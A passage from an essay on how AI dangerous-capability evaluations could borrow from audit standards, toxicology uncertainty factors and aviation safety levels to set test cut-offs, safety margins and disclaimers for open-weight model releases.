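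For AI, a regulator could require certain tests before every open-weight release, however harmless the developer thinks the model is. One could involve training the model for the dangerous task, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and another could use tasks the developer hasn't seen. Such a rule doesn't need an estimate of how likely the model is to be dangerous, which is an advantage when the developer would make that estimate. But developers of plainly weak models would have to do the same work, so the regulator would need an exemption for them as narrow as the one for revenue.

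### Estimates with nothing to sample

A company that is being sued has to estimate what it will pay, and the auditor can't check the figure against an invoice. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 540* (2023) allows the auditor to wait to see whether events before the audit report settle the matter, test how management arrived at its figure, or produce an independent estimate. It requires more persuasive evidence as the risk rises.

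An independent estimate can be a range if evidence supports both ends. Suppose management expects to pay £2 million and the auditor's evidence supports anything from £1.5 million to £4 million. The range is £2.5 million wide, or five times overall materiality. The auditor doesn't raise materiality to fit the range, and can accept the £2 million if it is otherwise reasonable. But the auditor must then look closely at whether management has made clear in the notes to the accounts how uncertain the figure is. If the amount is too uncertain for anyone to estimate reasonably, accounting rules may require management to leave it out of the main accounts and give an explanation in the notes instead.

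The elicitation gap is an estimate of this kind. If the evidence supports a gap between 5 and 15 points, the cut-off in the hacking example lies between 49.9% and 39.9%, for a 10% chance of a miss. A model that scores 45% would count as safe under the higher cut-off and dangerous under the lower one. The evaluator should use the cautious end of the range, 39.9%, unless better evidence narrows it, because a note about the uncertainty wouldn't protect the people at risk.

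Auditors also have to consider whether management's estimates are biased as a group, even if each is reasonable alone. The developer that allowed a 10% chance of a miss had assumed a 20% chance that its model was dangerous and a 50% chance that safeguards would fail. If it could also defend 10% and 25%, and used both, the allowed chance of a miss would rise to 40%.

A developer could easily copy one of the auditor's checks for bias. Auditors compare last year's estimates with what happened, and a developer could compare the gap it assumed before a release with what users later achieved. If it assumed a gap of 5 points and users gained 12, it would have reason to assume a larger gap next time.

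Auditors have found estimates difficult to audit. According to the *Post-Implementation Review of ISA 540 (Revised)* (2026), the IAASB revised the standard in 2018 partly because inspectors had repeatedly criticised audits of estimates. The IAASB is now asking whether auditors still struggle to challenge management's judgements.

### When the evidence runs out

If the auditor can't get enough evidence by any method, IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 705* (2026) rules out a clean opinion, even if the auditor has found no errors.

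| What the auditor has concluded | The problem is material but contained | The problem is material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The accounts are wrong | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The accounts could be wrong, but evidence is lacking | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

If a flood destroys the stock records at one warehouse, the auditor might approve the accounts "except for the possible effects" of errors in that stock. If it destroys most of the company's records, the auditor has to disclaim, which means giving no opinion. In extremely rare cases, an auditor may also have to disclaim despite having enough evidence about each of several uncertainties, because they can't tell how the uncertainties might combine.

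If management is withholding the evidence, the auditor must ask it to stop. If management refuses, the auditor must look for other evidence and usually must also report the refusal to the people who oversee management. If the auditor still can't get enough evidence and the possible errors are pervasive, the auditor must resign where that is practicable and legal, and otherwise disclaim an opinion.

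An evaluator could follow the same steps. Suppose a developer gives outside testers one week and only a version of the model that refuses dangerous requests. If the model does badly, the testers shouldn't report that they found no dangerous ability, since they had little chance of finding one. They could ask for more time and a version that doesn't refuse. If the developer said no, they could give an opinion on some abilities, such as hacking, but not on others, such as biology, or they could give no opinion at all.

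An auditor who can't reach a conclusion issues a disclaimer, which warns investors but doesn't close the company. When an AI evaluator can't reach a conclusion, someone has to decide what happens to the model. The safest default is to treat it as having reached the threshold, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. But an evaluator can never completely rule out a hidden ability, so applying this default strictly would restrict every model. Auditors avoid this problem because they need only "sufficient appropriate" evidence, not certainty. They can judge what is sufficient from decades of standards and inspections, while AI evaluators have much less to go on. Toxicologists and engineers have had to define sufficient evidence for dangers they couldn't measure directly.

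### Dividing the safe dose

Toxicologists often have to set a limit for people from experiments on animals. They take the highest dose at which they observed no harm and divide it by uncertainty factors, conventionally 10 because people may be more sensitive than the animals and another 10 because some people are more sensitive than others. Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh of the US Food and Drug Administration proposed the combined factor of 100 in 1954.

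Suppose rats show harm at 150 milligrams of a chemical per kilogram of body weight each day, but none at 50. The limit for people is 50 ÷ (10 × 10), or 0.5 milligrams per kilogram. A person weighing 60 kilograms could take in 30 milligrams a day.

Regulators can add factors when data are missing, for instance if the study was short or if even the lowest dose did harm. They can also reduce a factor when they have better data. Toxicologists often split the first 10 into a factor of 4 for how the body processes a chemical and 2.5 for how its tissues respond. If good evidence shows that rats and people process this chemical the same way, the 4 can drop to 1. The combined factor is then 25, and the limit rises to 2 milligrams per kilogram.

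Critics object that the factors of ten are conventions, and that nobody can say how much risk remains at the resulting limit. The factors can be too small, as with thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects in people at doses that rats tolerate. They can also be needlessly large when several cautious assumptions are multiplied together.

The method can also reward poor experiments, because a smaller study is more likely to miss harm and so support a high limit. If a dose harms one animal in ten, a study with 10 animals has a 35% chance of showing no harm, while a study with 50 has about a 0.5% chance. Toxicologists therefore often prefer to fit a curve to all the results and start from the dose expected to cause a small, fixed amount of harm, but they still divide that dose by uncertainty factors.

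An AI developer would first need a measure that can be divided meaningfully. Half a dose has a clear meaning, but a model that solves 30% of tasks isn't half as dangerous as one that solves 60%. Anthropic avoided this problem by defining its sixfold buffer, since abandoned, in terms of training compute, but it couldn't connect compute to test scores.

Effort is a more practical scale. A developer could estimate how much compute an attacker would use on a task and test with ten times as much, because its testers may be less skilled than attackers. It could multiply that by ten again because some attackers will use far more compute than others. If each doubling of the token limit kept adding about 5 percentage points to the success rate, as in AISI's illustration, a tenfold increase would add about 17 points and a hundredfold increase about 33.

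A developer that didn't run the larger test would have to subtract those points instead. In the hacking example, the cut-off would fall to about 38% with a factor of 10 and 22% with a factor of 100, which many harmless models would exceed. Running the larger test would usually be better. At AISI's price of about $10 for 50 million tokens, a tenfold budget for five attempts at each of the 150 tasks would cost about $75,000.

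### Levels of rigour in engineering

Butler and Finelli calculated that engineers can't test aircraft software for long enough to show that it fails less than once in a billion hours. Under DO-178C, the aviation industry's software standard, engineers instead work out what would happen to the aircraft if the software failed, and the worst result determines how rigorously they must develop and check it.

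| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives to meet | Objectives needing an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as a crash | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous, such as serious injuries to a few people | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

The tests also become more demanding. At Level C, engineers must run every statement in the program at least once. At Level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If the software deploys a brake only when the wheels are down and the aircraft is on the ground, they must test it with each condition false while the other is true.

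IEC 61508, a standard for industrial control systems, has four safety integrity levels and takes likelihood into account as well. Suppose a tank would burst once in 10 years without an automatic shut-off valve, and the plant's owner will tolerate one burst in 5,000 years. The valve system may then fail at most once in 500 times it is needed, which puts it in level 2, the level for failure rates between one in 100 and one in 1,000. Engineers can also assign a level by judging how severe an accident would be, how often people are exposed and whether they could escape. Higher levels call for more rigorous methods and more independent assessors.

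The main weakness of both standards is that engineers can complete every step and still build something unsafe. Nobody has shown that Level A work produces any particular failure rate. Engineers can also assign the wrong level. Boeing rated an unintended activation of MCAS, a flight-control function on the 737 MAX, as "major" in normal flight because it assumed pilots would quickly correct it. That rating required less analysis than a more severe one. MCAS contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

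A regulator could set similar levels for AI evaluations according to the worst plausible harm and whether the developer could withdraw the model. For a model with monitored access, the regulator might require automated tests and a review of failed attempts. If the developer published the weights, it might also require adversarial training and a second team of testers from outside the company. These levels could make testing more rigorous, but they would not give the same assurance about the model's design as they do for aircraft software. Aircraft engineers can trace each part of their code to a requirement, which nobody can do with the weights of a large AI model.

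### What each rule responds to

| | Audit sampling | Uncertainty factors | Engineering levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| What makes it stricter | A higher chance of error | Gaps in the data | Worse consequences of failure |
| Evidence needed | A sample from a complete list | A dose with no observed harm, or a fitted curve | Records of design and testing |
| Burden of proof | The auditor needs evidence before approving the accounts | Whoever wants a smaller factor must supply data | The developer must show that it met each objective |
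| How it can go wrong | The auditor underestimates the risk or chooses a loose threshold | A weak study misses the harm | Someone rates the failure as too mild |

Publishing a model's weights widens the gaps in the data, because nobody knows how users will modify the model, and it also makes mistakes harder to undo. A developer could therefore use either the toxicologists' or the engineers' reasoning to justify a stricter evaluation without knowing how likely a catastrophe is. Only the toxicologists' method directly lowers a limit. The engineers' method adds work, much as auditors do by enlarging a sample.

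Toxicologists also have a rule for when not to set a limit. A 2002 review by the US Environmental Protection Agency recommended a maximum combined factor of 3,000, and advised against setting any limit if four or more gaps in the data each needed a full factor of 10. An AI evaluator with that many gaps should disclaim an opinion instead of lowering the cut-off again.

### Whether a fixed margin is arbitrary

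A margin that isn't based on a probability may be far too wide for one model and too narrow for another. Suppose a regulator required every developer to set its cut-off 10 points below the score expected at the threshold. In the hacking example, the cut-off would be 50%. The developer would miss a model at the threshold about 2% of the time if the elicitation gap were 2 points, 11% of the time if it were 5, and half the time if it were 10.

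The objection is sound, but the alternative also depends on a number the developer has to estimate. A developer that claimed a gap of 2 points instead of 5 could raise its cut-off by 3 points. Outsiders would find that claim hard to disprove, whereas anyone can check whether a developer has subtracted 10. The FRC's 2013 review gives reason to be wary of discretion, because auditors who had a range to choose from often chose the top.

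A fixed margin is harder to manipulate only if the developer doesn't control the score it is measured from. A developer that chose the score expected at the threshold could raise it by 10 points and cancel the margin. The regulator would have to set that score too, or have independent experts do it.

The rule should also make developers justify any reduction in the margin. American pesticide law has taken this approach since 1996. Regulators must apply an extra safety factor of 10 to protect infants and children, and may use a different one only if reliable data show that it would be safe. An AI regulator could set a minimum margin of, say, 15 points for models with downloadable weights, and revise it as evidence accumulated about what users achieve. If the expected score were 60%, the cut-off would be at most 45%. A developer that calculated a cut-off of 38.4% would use that figure, but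 one that calculated 48.4% would have to use 45% unless it had trained the model for hacking and shown that the gap was small.
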